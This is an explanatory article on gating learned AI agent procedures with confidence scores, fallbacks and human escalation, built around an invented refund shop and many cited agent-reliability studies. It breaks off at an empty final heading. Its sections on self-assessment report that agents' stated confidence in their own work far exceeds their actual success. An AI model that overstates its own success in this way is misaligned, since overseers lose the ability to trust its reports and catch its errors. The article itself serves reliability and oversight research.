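# Running learned agent plans under uncertainty: confidence thresholds, fallbacks and human oversight in bounded procedures

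## What is a learned agent plan, and what has to be decided when it runs?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are external functions that read from or write to other systems, such as by querying a database, making a payment or sending an email. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* says an agent works in a loop. The model picks a tool, the program executes the call and returns the result, and the model picks again, until it produces a final answer, an error occurs or the loop reaches its turn limit. One execution of a task, from request to end, is called a run or, in research papers, also a trajectory.

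Much of the work that companies give to agents recurs. Similar returned parcels, locked accounts and failed servers turn up hundreds of times a day. A deliberating agent works out each case afresh, reasoning over the task and the results so far to choose each step. A learned plan is a procedure, extracted from past runs or trained into a model, that a system can run again without working it out. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes a related distinction between workflows, where predefined code fixes the path, and agents, where the model directs its own process. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) likewise describes a fully autonomous agent as deciding which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop, and a workflow as setting the overall flow and its checkpoints in advance. A learned plan is close to a workflow whose path comes from experience instead of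 from a programmer.

A learned plan can reduce an agent's cost and response time. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) tested this on a benchmark in which simulated customers call a telephone company about faults on their phones. They computed the best move for each recurring situation once, from past cases and conversations. A small controller then sent those moves and called the language model only on turns it could not handle. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, the cost of a conversation fell from $0.43–$0.49 to $0.012–$0.024, and the customer's total waiting time fell from about 80 seconds to about three. Opus solved nearly every task with or without the controller. The moves could be reused because the same decisions recurred in different wording. The 1,721 training conversations contained 18,254 distinct agent messages but only 69 distinct situations for the controller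 to act on. Language models played the customers, and real callers may vary more.

Agents can also be inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with 15 models and found that agents able to solve a task often don't solve it on every run. Vatsa and Eiers saw the same with a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B. On its own, the model succeeded in 67% of attempts but solved only 40% of tasks on all three tries. When the controller made the routine decisions, the model solved 93% of tasks on all three.

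Less rigorous evidence from live operation supports the same conclusion. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a Microsoft system that resolves faults in a cloud network and turns repeatedly successful agent runs into fixed workflows. Over eight months, the share of runs that needed no language model rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents doubled. Malik notes that these observations come from one platform and lack a control group.

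An agent that deliberates reads each case and may notice an unusual detail, but it loses that chance when it runs a learned plan. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes the two extremes as a hardcoded program, which runs only what its author wrote, and an agent steered by a model, which can do anything but comes with no guarantees.

A model running a learned plan does not always notice when the plan doesn't fit. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, gave models written procedures distilled from past successes, then tested them on tasks that resembled those successes but needed a different tool. They measured how far a model's raw score for the most attractive wrong tool exceeded its score for the right tool or for abstaining. That margin rose 47%, from 7.31 with no stored procedure in the prompt to 10.71 with two. It dropped to 2.26 when the procedures also included the conditions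 under which they did not apply. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier studies, that a stored experience can be relevant to the task and have worked before but still not fit the current case.

### An invented refund procedure

As an example, an online shop handles refund requests in five steps: it looks up the order, checks eligibility, computes the amount, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. The shop and its figures are invented.

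| Item | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Refund requests | 1,000 a day |
| Cost of a wrong refund | $40 |
| Human review of one request | $4 and three minutes |
| One run by a deliberating agent | $0.50 |
| One run of the learned plan | close enough to zero to ignore |

The $0.50 is in line with what Vatsa and Eiers paid per conversation. Sending every request to a deliberating agent would cost the shop $500 a day, and sending every request to a person would cost $4,000 and take 50 hours of work. Running the learned plan on every request would avoid both expenses, but one wrong refund costs as much as 80 runs by a deliberating agent. If the plan got 2% of requests wrong, the shop would lose $800 a day, more than the $500 it would spend on sending them all to the agent.

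Refunds are a fair test because only some of them need judgement. OpenAI's guide lists refund approval among the jobs that need nuanced judgement and therefore suit an agent. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The shop can decide most refund requests from the order record alone, but it has to identify which ones.

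The gate is the rule that does this sorting. It compares a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 meant to be the probability that a run or a step will succeed, with a threshold. If the confidence is at or above the threshold, the learned plan proceeds automatically. Otherwise a fallback takes over, which may be a deliberating agent, a question to the customer, a human decision (an escalation) or a safe stop. The automation rate is the share of runs that the plan completes without any fallback.

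Someone also has to define what counts as success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring an agent over the entire run and not just its final result. The shop follows this and counts a run as successful if the right customer gets the right amount and every required step took place. A run that skipped the eligibility check fails, even if it happened to pay the right amount.

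### Two requests at the gate

For now, we'll assume the shop's threshold is 0.90; a real shop would work it out from the costs in the table. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and gives the order number. Thousands of past requests looked like this one, and the confidence is 0.97, so the plan runs without a model reasoning about any step. It looks up the order, finds that it was delivered nine days ago and has a 30-day return window, reads that the customer paid $38 by card, issues the refund and sends the confirmation.

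Another customer wants her money back for "the blue one", which came late. Her account shows two recent orders with something blue in them, so the confidence is 0.55 and the plan does not start. The sensible fallback is to ask her which order she means. She replies, the confidence rises to 0.93 and the plan looks up the order. The return window, counted from the date of purchase, closed yesterday, but the parcel was two weeks late and the shop's policy has no rule for late deliveries. The gate escalates the case to a reviewer, who spends three minutes on it and allows the refund. The plan must then compute the amount. She paid half with a gift card, and no past run contains a split payment, so a deliberating agent works out how much goes back to each payment method. Then the payment system times out without reporting whether the money went through. Trying again might pay her twice, so the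 gate stops the run and saves its state until someone can find out.

Few real requests go wrong in this many ways, but hers shows that a gate can act before the run and between steps. Refusing before the run leaves nothing to undo, but the confidence can then be based only on the request and what the system already holds. A gate between steps can also use what the earlier steps found. It is most valuable directly before an action that the shop cannot easily reverse, which here is the fourth step.

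Developers' tools already support both. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks that can block a request before the main model starts, and approvals that pause a run before a tool call with side effects. Once a person approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes from its saved state. Such a pause need not depend on confidence. OpenAI's guide lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person until the agent has earned trust, and repeated failure as a separate reason to involve a person.

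*Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a working design for a step gate based on confidence. Ordinary code executes the steps that the data fully determine, and a large model does the open-ended writing. When a step requires choosing from a known list of options, a small model scores them in a single pass. The system accepts the top option only if its probability exceeds a threshold (0.918 in one version), and otherwise passes the choice to the large model. On three benchmarks not used to train the small model, a version with thresholds tuned to each benchmark cut the cost of a run by 75 to 91% compared with an agent that used the large model throughout, with no loss of task success.

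### What the confidence has to get right

The gate's decisions depend on the confidence score it receives. Suppose the shop runs the plan on ten requests without a gate, has people check the results, and compares two ways of producing that score.

| Run | Result | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | correct | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 | correct | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 4 | correct | 0.97 | 0.80 |
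| 5 | correct | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 6 | correct | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 7 | correct | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 9 | correct | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches the observed success rate, so nine in ten of the runs that receive 0.9 should succeed. Score B is perfectly calibrated on these ten runs, since it gives all of them 0.80 and eight were correct. Score A is overconfident, since it averages 0.94. A shop that read this average as a success rate would budget for 60 wrong refunds in 1,000 requests, or $2,400 a day. At the actual rate of eight in ten, it would make 200 wrong refunds, costing $8,000 a day.

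Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks successful runs above failed ones, regardless of its calibration. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This equals the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the successful run has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The table has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. Score A orders all but the pair of runs 8 and 9 correctly, so its AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Score B ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

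Score B is useless for the gate because it gives every run 0.80. Any threshold up to 0.80 lets all ten runs through, including two wrong refunds that cost $80, and any higher threshold lets none through. Score A, with a threshold of 0.93, lets through seven runs, all correct, and sends three to a fallback, which costs $1.50 if a deliberating agent takes them. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that a forecast that always equals the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which cases will go wrong. The shop can rescale Score A against observed results, given many more than ten runs, but rescaling Score B would still give every run the same score.

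Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models. Good calibration alone is therefore no reason to expect a confidence gate to work.

Confidence signals may also become reliable too late to be useful. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied deep-research agents, which search the web for obscure facts. The confidence an agent stated at its last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but no signal they tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through. These figures may not carry over to a five-step refund, because the agents often abandoned one line of search for another and a refund leaves little room for that. But the money has gone by the last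 step of the refund procedure, so a signal that was reliable only then would come too late to stop the payment.

### Why one number cannot choose the fallback

A confidence score with good calibration and discrimination can help the gate identify the late blue item as a risky case, but it doesn't determine how to respond. The right response to her request changed from step to step because the source of the doubt changed. In their survey, Lin and colleagues separate these sources and warn that a method that compresses them into a single score cannot, by itself, identify the right response.

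Her first message was ambiguous because "the blue one" had two reasonable readings. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the task itself. A stronger model or a longer chain of reasoning would not have resolved it. Only she knew which one she meant, so the agent needed to ask her.

With the split payment, the request was clear but the knowledge needed to handle it was missing, which is epistemic uncertainty. Asking the customer would not have helped. If the answer exists in a policy document or follows from how gift cards work, a system can retrieve it or have a deliberating agent work it out. The late parcel is slightly different because the shop had never made a rule for it, so somebody with the authority to make one has to decide.

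The payment timeout came from outside the model. Tools return errors, stale records and partial results, and checking the model's confidence cannot reveal that a payment system is down. Lin and colleagues list verification, repeated queries and checks against another source as the responses. The shop can repeat an order lookup as often as it likes, but retrying a refund may issue a second one, so the safe response to the timeout is to check the payment's status without resending it. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool's risk in advance by whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, so that a high rating can trigger a check or an escalation before the call.

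## How are plans learned from past runs?

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how a robot at the Stanford Research Institute learned to fetch boxes from neighbouring rooms. A planning program called STRIPS first found the actions for one task, such as going through a particular door and pushing a particular box back. The system then replaced the names of the door, rooms and box with variables wherever it could prove that the plan would still work. For each step, it also stored the facts that had to be true for the rest of the plan to succeed from there. A second program, PLANEX, checked these facts after every action and resumed from the latest step whose facts were all true, so it could skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. If no step had all its facts true, PLANEX called STRIPS to make a new plan.

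The PLANEX gate needed no probabilities because programmers had written down what every action required and changed. A refund tool usually comes with a list of its inputs but no full account of what must be true before the shop should use it. Current methods have to infer those conditions from traces, the records of past runs. Vatsa and Eiers's controller did so by solving a decision problem over logged cases. The methods below mostly reuse what past agents did, and they give a gate different kinds of evidence.

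### Matching a request to a stored plan

The simplest method saves the plan from a successful run and reuses it when a similar request arrives. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a small model reduces each request to a keyword for its general goal. A question about Costco's working capital ratio in 2019 becomes "working capital ratio". If the store contains that exact keyword, a small, cheap model adapts the stored template to the new company and year. Otherwise, a large model plans from scratch. After a correct run, the system removes the reasoning, names and numbers from the log to make a new template.

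Across five sets of tasks, this cut costs by an average of 50.31% compared with using the large model for all planning, and kept 96.61% of its accuracy. It also cut total time by 27.28% on a set of finance questions. Cleaning up the logs into templates raised accuracy on those questions to 85.5%, from 72% when the small model received the full log of an earlier run.

Requiring an exact keyword match is cautious, since two different keywords can describe the same task. Zhang and colleagues also tried the alternative, which is to match keywords by similarity. This method converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists, and measures how close two lists are. The system treats two requests as the same task if their similarity score reaches a set minimum, called the similarity threshold.

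| Match required | Finance questions matched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact keyword | 46% | 85.5% |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 54% | 83.0% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 64% | 77.0% |

Each step down the table adds worse matches than the one before. For every hundred questions, loosening the rule to 0.8 matched eight more and lost 2.5 correct answers. Loosening it again to 0.6 matched another ten and lost six more correct answers. If the new matches caused the whole loss, the second group produced wrong answers about twice as often as the first.

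Comparing whole requests can also miss good matches. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) gives the example of two people booking tickets between different cities on different days. Both need the same plan, but their requests scored below the similarity threshold of 0.75. The paper's system, AgentReuse, first classifies what the user wants to do, such as book something. It then removes the cities and dates, compares what is left with stored requests of the same kind, and reuses the stored plan with the new details if the score is at least 0.75.

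On requests to personal assistants, 99.31% of AgentReuse's matches were correct (precision), and it matched 95.13% of the requests that could have reused a plan (recall). Recall fell to 82.62% when it left the details in the requests. In 93 of 100 trials, the reused plan gave the same response as a newly generated one.

But the precision figure gives too favorable a picture, because nearly every request in the test could reuse a plan. The published results imply about 2,464 correct matches, 17 false matches, 126 missed matches and 37 correct rejections. Only about 54 requests needed a new plan, and AgentReuse gave an old one to 17 of them, or nearly a third.

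Errors at that rate would be expensive for the refund shop. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 daily requests fit the refund plan, and the other 100 are for something else, such as an exchange or a repair. At AgentReuse's rates, the gate would miss 44 of the 900, and running the deliberating agent on those would cost $22. It would also wrongly accept about 31 of the other 100. If each led to a wrong refund, the shop would lose $1,240 a day, well over the $500 it would pay to send every request to the agent. The eligibility check would probably catch some of these, and 54 requests are too few to give a precise rate. Still, a missed match costs the shop $0.50 and a false one can cost $40, so it should tolerate many missed matches to avoid one false match. Li and colleagues found that raising the threshold has this effect, since it increases precision and reduces recall.

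A similarity threshold can't account for facts that are missing from the request. Two customers might send the same sentence about a cracked kettle, though one paid by card and the other paid half with a gift card. The difference appears only in the order records, which the plan reads after the match.

### Compiling traces into a workflow

A trace records an agent's mistakes and unnecessary steps along with the steps the task requires. An agent handling a refund might read the tool's documentation, mistype the order number, look up the order twice and then check whether the customer is eligible. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) try to remove the unneeded steps and turn the rest into a program. A language model follows their written instructions to examine a group of traces of the same task, comparing the inputs of repeated calls to decide which to keep. If the inputs changed until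 a call succeeded, it treats the earlier calls as failed attempts and keeps only the last one. If each call looked up a different item, it treats the repetition as part of the task. It also drops calls whose results no later step used.

The system then works out which steps depend on each other. One call may follow another because it needs the earlier result, or only because the agent happened to make them in that order. TraceCompiler records a dependency only if an input to the later call contains a value that must have come from the earlier one. To establish this, it has to rule out the user's request, fixed settings, the tool's default values and every other earlier call as sources. If another source is plausible, it marks the dependency as suspected and does not enforce the order. In the refund procedure, the amount passed to the payment tool could have come only from the step that computed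 it, so that step has to run first.

El Yadouni and Li tested a simple programmed version of this rule on 15,775 known dependencies in synthetic travel dialogues. It had a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.943, whereas assuming that every call depends on the one just before it gave a precision of only 0.584. Ruling out other origins contributed little to this result, because it left an average of 8.2 possible sources for each value, from which the program picked the most recent. Picking at random instead reduced precision to 0.403. When the program accepted a dependency only if a single source remained, it made no errors but found just 7.1% of the dependencies. The full version, in which a language model applies the rule with judgement, got 248 of 250 dependencies right, but this was a single run, and El Yadouni and Li did not release its individual predictions.

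The rule also misses that a refund's eligibility must be checked before payment. The payment tool doesn't take the check's yes-or-no answer as an input, so no value flows from one step to the other. TraceCompiler has a label for steps that policy requires, which could keep the check in place, but the accuracy figures above don't measure how well that works.

El Yadouni and Li tried to compile two tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. In the first, an agent requested money from someone through the payment service Venmo. Three runs had used a total of 34 calls, and the compiled workflow needed 11 for the same three requests, provided the user was already logged in. A language model still had to choose where to look for the recipient. Two runs had found the recipient in the user's Venmo friends and the third in the phone's contacts, and nothing in the traces explained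 the choice.

To test the workflow on requests it had not seen, El Yadouni and Li held out each run in turn and allowed only the branches that appeared in the other two. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks on the final state of the applications. Two of the requests passed all seven of their checks, and the third passed only one. Its recipient was not among the user's Venmo friends, and neither of the other runs had searched the phone's contacts, so the workflow escalated and requested no money. The refund shop would also want its workflow to escalate at the first split payment, since a missing branch is a clear reason to stop. This is a small result, though, and the score does not measure the compiler alone, because they translated the workflow into working code by hand and wrote their own rules for reading each request.

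The test also showed that a trace records what an agent did but not what else would have worked. El Yadouni and Li first concluded that the task needed both ways of finding the recipient, but when they ran the alternatives, searching the phone's contacts worked for all three requests. A gate that stops at every unobserved branch will therefore sometimes stop a run that would have succeeded.

For the second task, TraceCompiler refused to produce a workflow. The agent had used a to-do list to change a music playlist, but the logs had merged adding and removing songs into one action and dropped the details. The agent had read the instructions for both in all three runs, so the compiler could not determine which change it had made. A wrong guess would add songs the user wanted removed, or remove songs the user wanted added. A shop would have the same problem if its logs recorded only "balance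 adjusted", which could mean a refund or a charge. Refusing at this stage prevents the error in every later run. El Yadouni and Li don't report how often the compiler would refuse across AppWorld's 56 recurring tasks, so its usefulness for a typical company is unknown.

Even a correct workflow needs a way to decide which requests it should handle. TraceCompiler's design uses a router, which compares each new request with the compiled tasks and sends anything below a similarity threshold to a general agent. This brings back the risk of false matches. El Yadouni and Li did not test the router, even though it can trigger a workflow that requests money.

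### Mapping the usual order of steps

Traces can also show which steps usually follow which. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turn traces into finite-state machines, which are maps with a fixed set of states and permitted moves between them. They label each message in a trace by its type, such as a call to a particular tool. Each label becomes a state, and each pair of consecutive labels becomes a move. They drop moves that occurred only once, unless a state has no other exit. The machines for twelve public datasets had between 7 and 43 states, and each took less than a second to build.

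The machine also estimates how likely each move is. It adds one to every count so that no move has a probability of zero:

P(next step | current step) = (times this step came next + 1) ÷ (times any step came next + number of labels)

Suppose the shop has 1,000 traces with six labels, one for each of the five steps and one for escalation. After the order lookup, 980 runs went on to the eligibility check and 20 escalated. The probability of the eligibility check is 981/1,006, or about 0.975. No run went straight from the lookup to computing the amount, so that move has a probability of 1/1,006, or about 0.001. The surprise of a move is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is 0.04 bits for the normal move and about 10 bits for the one that skips the eligibility check.

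Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to predict failure from this surprise and from features such as how often a run visited each state and how many errors occurred there. On new runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.941 for a telephone company's customer service and 0.799 for SWE-agent, which repairs software. Halfway through a SWE-agent run, its AUROC was about 0.73. That is better than the midway signals for deep-research agents, though the two kinds of task are very different.

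By contrast, the share of a run's steps that the machine could reproduce had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. Most failed runs stayed on paths that earlier runs had also taken. A gate can therefore treat leaving the known paths as a warning sign, but staying on them is only weak evidence that a run will succeed. The labels also omit most details, so a $38 refund and a mistaken $380 refund for the same kettle take the same path.

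Cho and colleagues also built a monitor from two simple rules, one of which detects runs that go in circles. On SWE-agent runs, it raised the alarm 32% of the way through on average and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.904. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.914. At about the same point in the runs, the machine's features ranked failing runs above successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.66. The shop should compare a monitor with an alarm on every run before trusting it.

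Finite-state machines can also help an agent choose its next step, but not reliably enough to replace the agent. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the machine's probabilities and common continuations, and asked it to predict the next recorded action. On web tasks it was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 65.5% when it received workflows taken from successful runs. On airline customer service tasks it was right 57.3% of the time with the machine's information and 56.5% with the workflows.

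### Training the procedure into a model

A model can also store a procedure in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, start from a flowchart instead of logs. They choose paths through it and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a conversation for each path. They then train a small model on these conversations until it follows the procedure without seeing the flowchart. A company could train on its own successful traces in a similar way, but this study did not test that.

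They compared the small models with two systems that used Sonnet 4.5. One had the whole flowchart in its prompt. In the other, called an orchestrator, a program followed the flowchart and prompted the model at each step. Each system handled 200 simulated customers per task, and Sonnet 4.5 also scored the conversations from 1 to 5. A task-success score of 3 or less counted as a failure.

| | Travel booking | Zoom support | Insurance claims |
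|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the flowchart | 14 | 14 | 55 |
| Size of the trained model (parameters) | 3 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Task success, trained model | 4.11 | 4.50 | 4.47 |
| Task success, flowchart in the prompt | 4.53 | 4.92 | 4.78 |
| Failure rate, trained model | 5.5% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Failure rate, orchestrator | 24.0% | 9.0% | 17.0% |
| Times cheaper than flowchart in the prompt | 128 | 296 | 462 |

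The 8-billion-parameter models scored 87% to 98% of what Sonnet 4.5 scored with the flowchart on all five quality measures. Training cost about $50 to $80, including the synthetic conversations. Dennis and colleagues estimate that retraining after a change to the procedure takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight H200 chips, or three to four hours on a single A100.

The lower failure rates in travel and insurance do not show that training makes a model more reliable in general. On travel booking, the trained model failed in 5.5% of conversations. The same 3-billion-parameter model without the training did about the same, failing in 4.5%, when a program guided it through the flowchart. The judge also scored conversations, not bookings or payments. One conversation received full marks for task success even though it placed Kyoto's Gion Festival, which is held in July, in late May or early June. If a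 trained model handled all the shop's refunds and 9% of them came out wrong, the shop would lose $3,600 a day, so it would need a gate.

But the gate can check little in a trained model, because the model has no list of steps and branches to inspect. A compiled workflow has one, so a program can detect that the eligibility check hasn't run or that no past run contained a split payment. With a trained model, the shop could still put a check in front of the payment tool, but it would have to write that check separately.

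The model does provide a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities are most useful when the model must pick from a fixed list, such as approve, decline or escalate. The step gate in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* works this way. In ordinary conversation, the probabilities reflect both the decision and its wording. Even when a model is almost certain to approve a refund, its probability may be split between "Your refund is approved" and "We've approved your refund". Dennis and colleagues did not test whether their models' token probabilities predict failure.

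A learned procedure can improve with experience without being stored in a model's weights. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores it as a graph in which each link between steps has a written condition, guidance and a list of pitfalls. A language model compares failed runs with successful ones and proposes edits, and the system keeps an edit only if performance on a separate set of tasks does not fall. In 21 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, this method matched or beat all seven alternatives, most of which reused past experience in other forms. The graph only guides the agent, which still has to reason about what to do, but people can read and correct the graph's conditions. These conditions serve much the same purpose as the facts that PLANEX checked, but a language model has to interpret them, while PLANEX could prove whether its facts held.

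### Comparing the signals

The methods offer a gate four main signals, and each one misses something that the shop cares about.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a stored request | Before the run | A request for a different task | An unusual order behind a familiar request |
| Number of supporting traces | Before the run and at each branch | A plan based on little experience | A mistake that all the traces share |
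| Unobserved branch | When the run reaches it | A case that no past run contained | A wrong decision on a familiar path |
| Token probability | At each choice a model makes | A close call between two options | A confident mistake |

The number of supporting traces is the easiest evidence to overrate. By default, TraceCompiler sets aside any group with fewer than five traces, and both of its AppWorld tasks had only three. If n independent runs of a plan all succeed, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is still 45% after five successes and falls to 1% only after 299 successes in a row, assuming that future requests resemble the past ones.

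An unobserved branch is also more informative when there are many traces. Cho and colleagues show that if a procedure has r possible moves and each appears in at least a share p of runs, then (1/p) × ln(r/δ) runs are enough to see all of them with probability 1 − δ. If the refund procedure has ten moves and the rarest occurs in one run in 200, the shop needs about 1,060 runs, roughly a day's requests, for a 95% chance of seeing every move. If a branch is still missing after a day, the case is probably rare, but after only 50 runs the shop may just not have seen enough requests.

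The shop would have to compare each of these signals with the checked results of past runs before treating it as a calibrated confidence. But it can stop a run automatically at an unobserved branch before a payment without estimating any probability.

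## How well can an agent's success be predicted?

The shop can stop a refund at an unobserved branch without a confidence estimate, but most of the failed runs that Cho and colleagues studied stayed on familiar paths. The gate therefore needs an estimate for requests that look ordinary. Researchers have five main ways of producing one.

### Five ways to produce a confidence

The simplest way to predict an agent's success is to ask the model. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) prompts a customer-service agent for the probability that its current response or action is correct. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the agent attaches a numerical confidence and a one-sentence explanation to every action. Asking takes about one extra line of output and needs no past data. The wording of the question matters because the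 chance that the current step is right can differ greatly from the chance that the whole run will succeed.

A second method uses token probabilities. Suppose a model drafts a refund call of 20 tokens, giving 19 of them a probability of 0.999 and one digit of the amount a probability of 0.70. The product of all 20, 0.69, is the probability of the whole call. The geometric average per token is 0.98, which obscures the model's uncertainty about the amount. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores on eight small open models. The product was generally the best at ranking correct calls above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 on a mixture of four kinds of task, while the average was badly overconfident.

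A system can also draft the call several times and check whether the drafts agree. Semantic entropy groups drafts with the same meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. If seven of ten drafts specify a $38 refund and three specify $19, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero. In Ye and colleagues' main test, semantic entropy with ten drafts had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly worse than using the probability of a single draft. The models gave tokens in function calls an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions, so a model that made a mistake often repeated it in every draft.

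Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced, looks at the whole run. It turns the run's token probabilities into 48 features. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, what it looks like at the first and last steps, and how long the run is. A logistic regression then combines them:

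confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, and the weights w and the constant b come from past runs labelled as successes or failures. One version sets most of the weights to zero, which helps when there are few labelled runs.

The last method trains the agent itself to predict whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a model attempt the same task six times and state its confidence c at each step. Each stated confidence received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if that attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. Under this rule, stating the true probability of success gives the highest average reward. If an attempt has an 80% chance of success, stating 0.8 gives an average reward of 0.84, while stating 1.0 gives 0.80.

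| Method | What it needs | Labelled runs needed | Usable before any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | One more question to the model | None | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities | None | Yes, on a drafted call |
| Agreement among samples | Several drafts | None | Yes, on drafted calls |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Token probabilities from a finished run | Yes | Not as tested |
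| Training on outcomes | Access to the model's weights | Yes | Yes, from the first step |

The first three methods can produce a score without labels, but the shop would still need checked results to calibrate it. The shop must also sample only drafts, because repeating a complete run could pay the customer twice.

### Asking agents about their own patches

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' stated confidence on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software problems that typically require changes to several files. Three models each attempted a patch for every task. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, during it, or after seeing the finished patch. The estimating agent could read the code but not run tests.

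| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate for finished patches | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC for finished patches | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Seeing the patch did not improve the ranking. The earlier estimates were slightly better for all three models, although 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% probability of success because it did not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

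Estimates made partway through were no more useful. Confidence fell as the work progressed in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell in successful runs too. Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 0.05 of each other. A gate that stopped runs whenever confidence fell would have stopped successful runs as well as failed ones.

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, and measured the effect with expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average gap between confidence and actual success rate across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. On the ten refunds in the first section, Score A has an ECE of 0.14 and Score B an ECE of zero.

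Telling the models to look for bugs reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. But GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good patches as for bad ones, so the instruction only made it more pessimistic. Adjusting GPT's original estimates to match labelled results reduced its ECE to 0.01 without a second review. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though this could also be chance. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per patch, about as much as a full run of the shop's deliberating agent.

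These models are about a year old, and the gap may have narrowed since, because Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in newer models. In a smaller study of 2,004 decisions, stated confidence was useful on structured question answering, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, but of little use on software repairs, which suggests that the kind of task matters as well. The study used Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the first half of 2025, so the difference between the two kinds of task is more likely to hold for current models than the exact figures are.

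### When confidence becomes informative

The confidence of the deep-research agents in the first section separated successful runs from failed ones well at the last step (an AUROC of 0.85) but not halfway through (at most 0.60). The agents were also overconfident. Li and colleagues found that their average stated confidence was 77% halfway through a run and 65% at the end, while only 31% of runs succeeded.

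Early confidence was a weak predictor of success because it often concerned a search that the agent later gave up. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, even though it was getting closer to the answer, then rose to 85% when it combined the clues and found the right man.

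Li and colleagues counted these changes of direction by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On BrowseComp, one of their three benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one, and the average was 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and the final result stayed below 0.15 before the last change, and had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

They then tested three of the models on 89 command-line tasks, where agents change direction less often. Halfway through, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78. One likely reason is that commands change files, so an early mistake persists and affects later steps, whereas an abandoned web search changes nothing. A refund is more like the command-line tasks, because if the plan looks up the wrong order, every later step uses the wrong record.

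### Comparing confidence with a step counter

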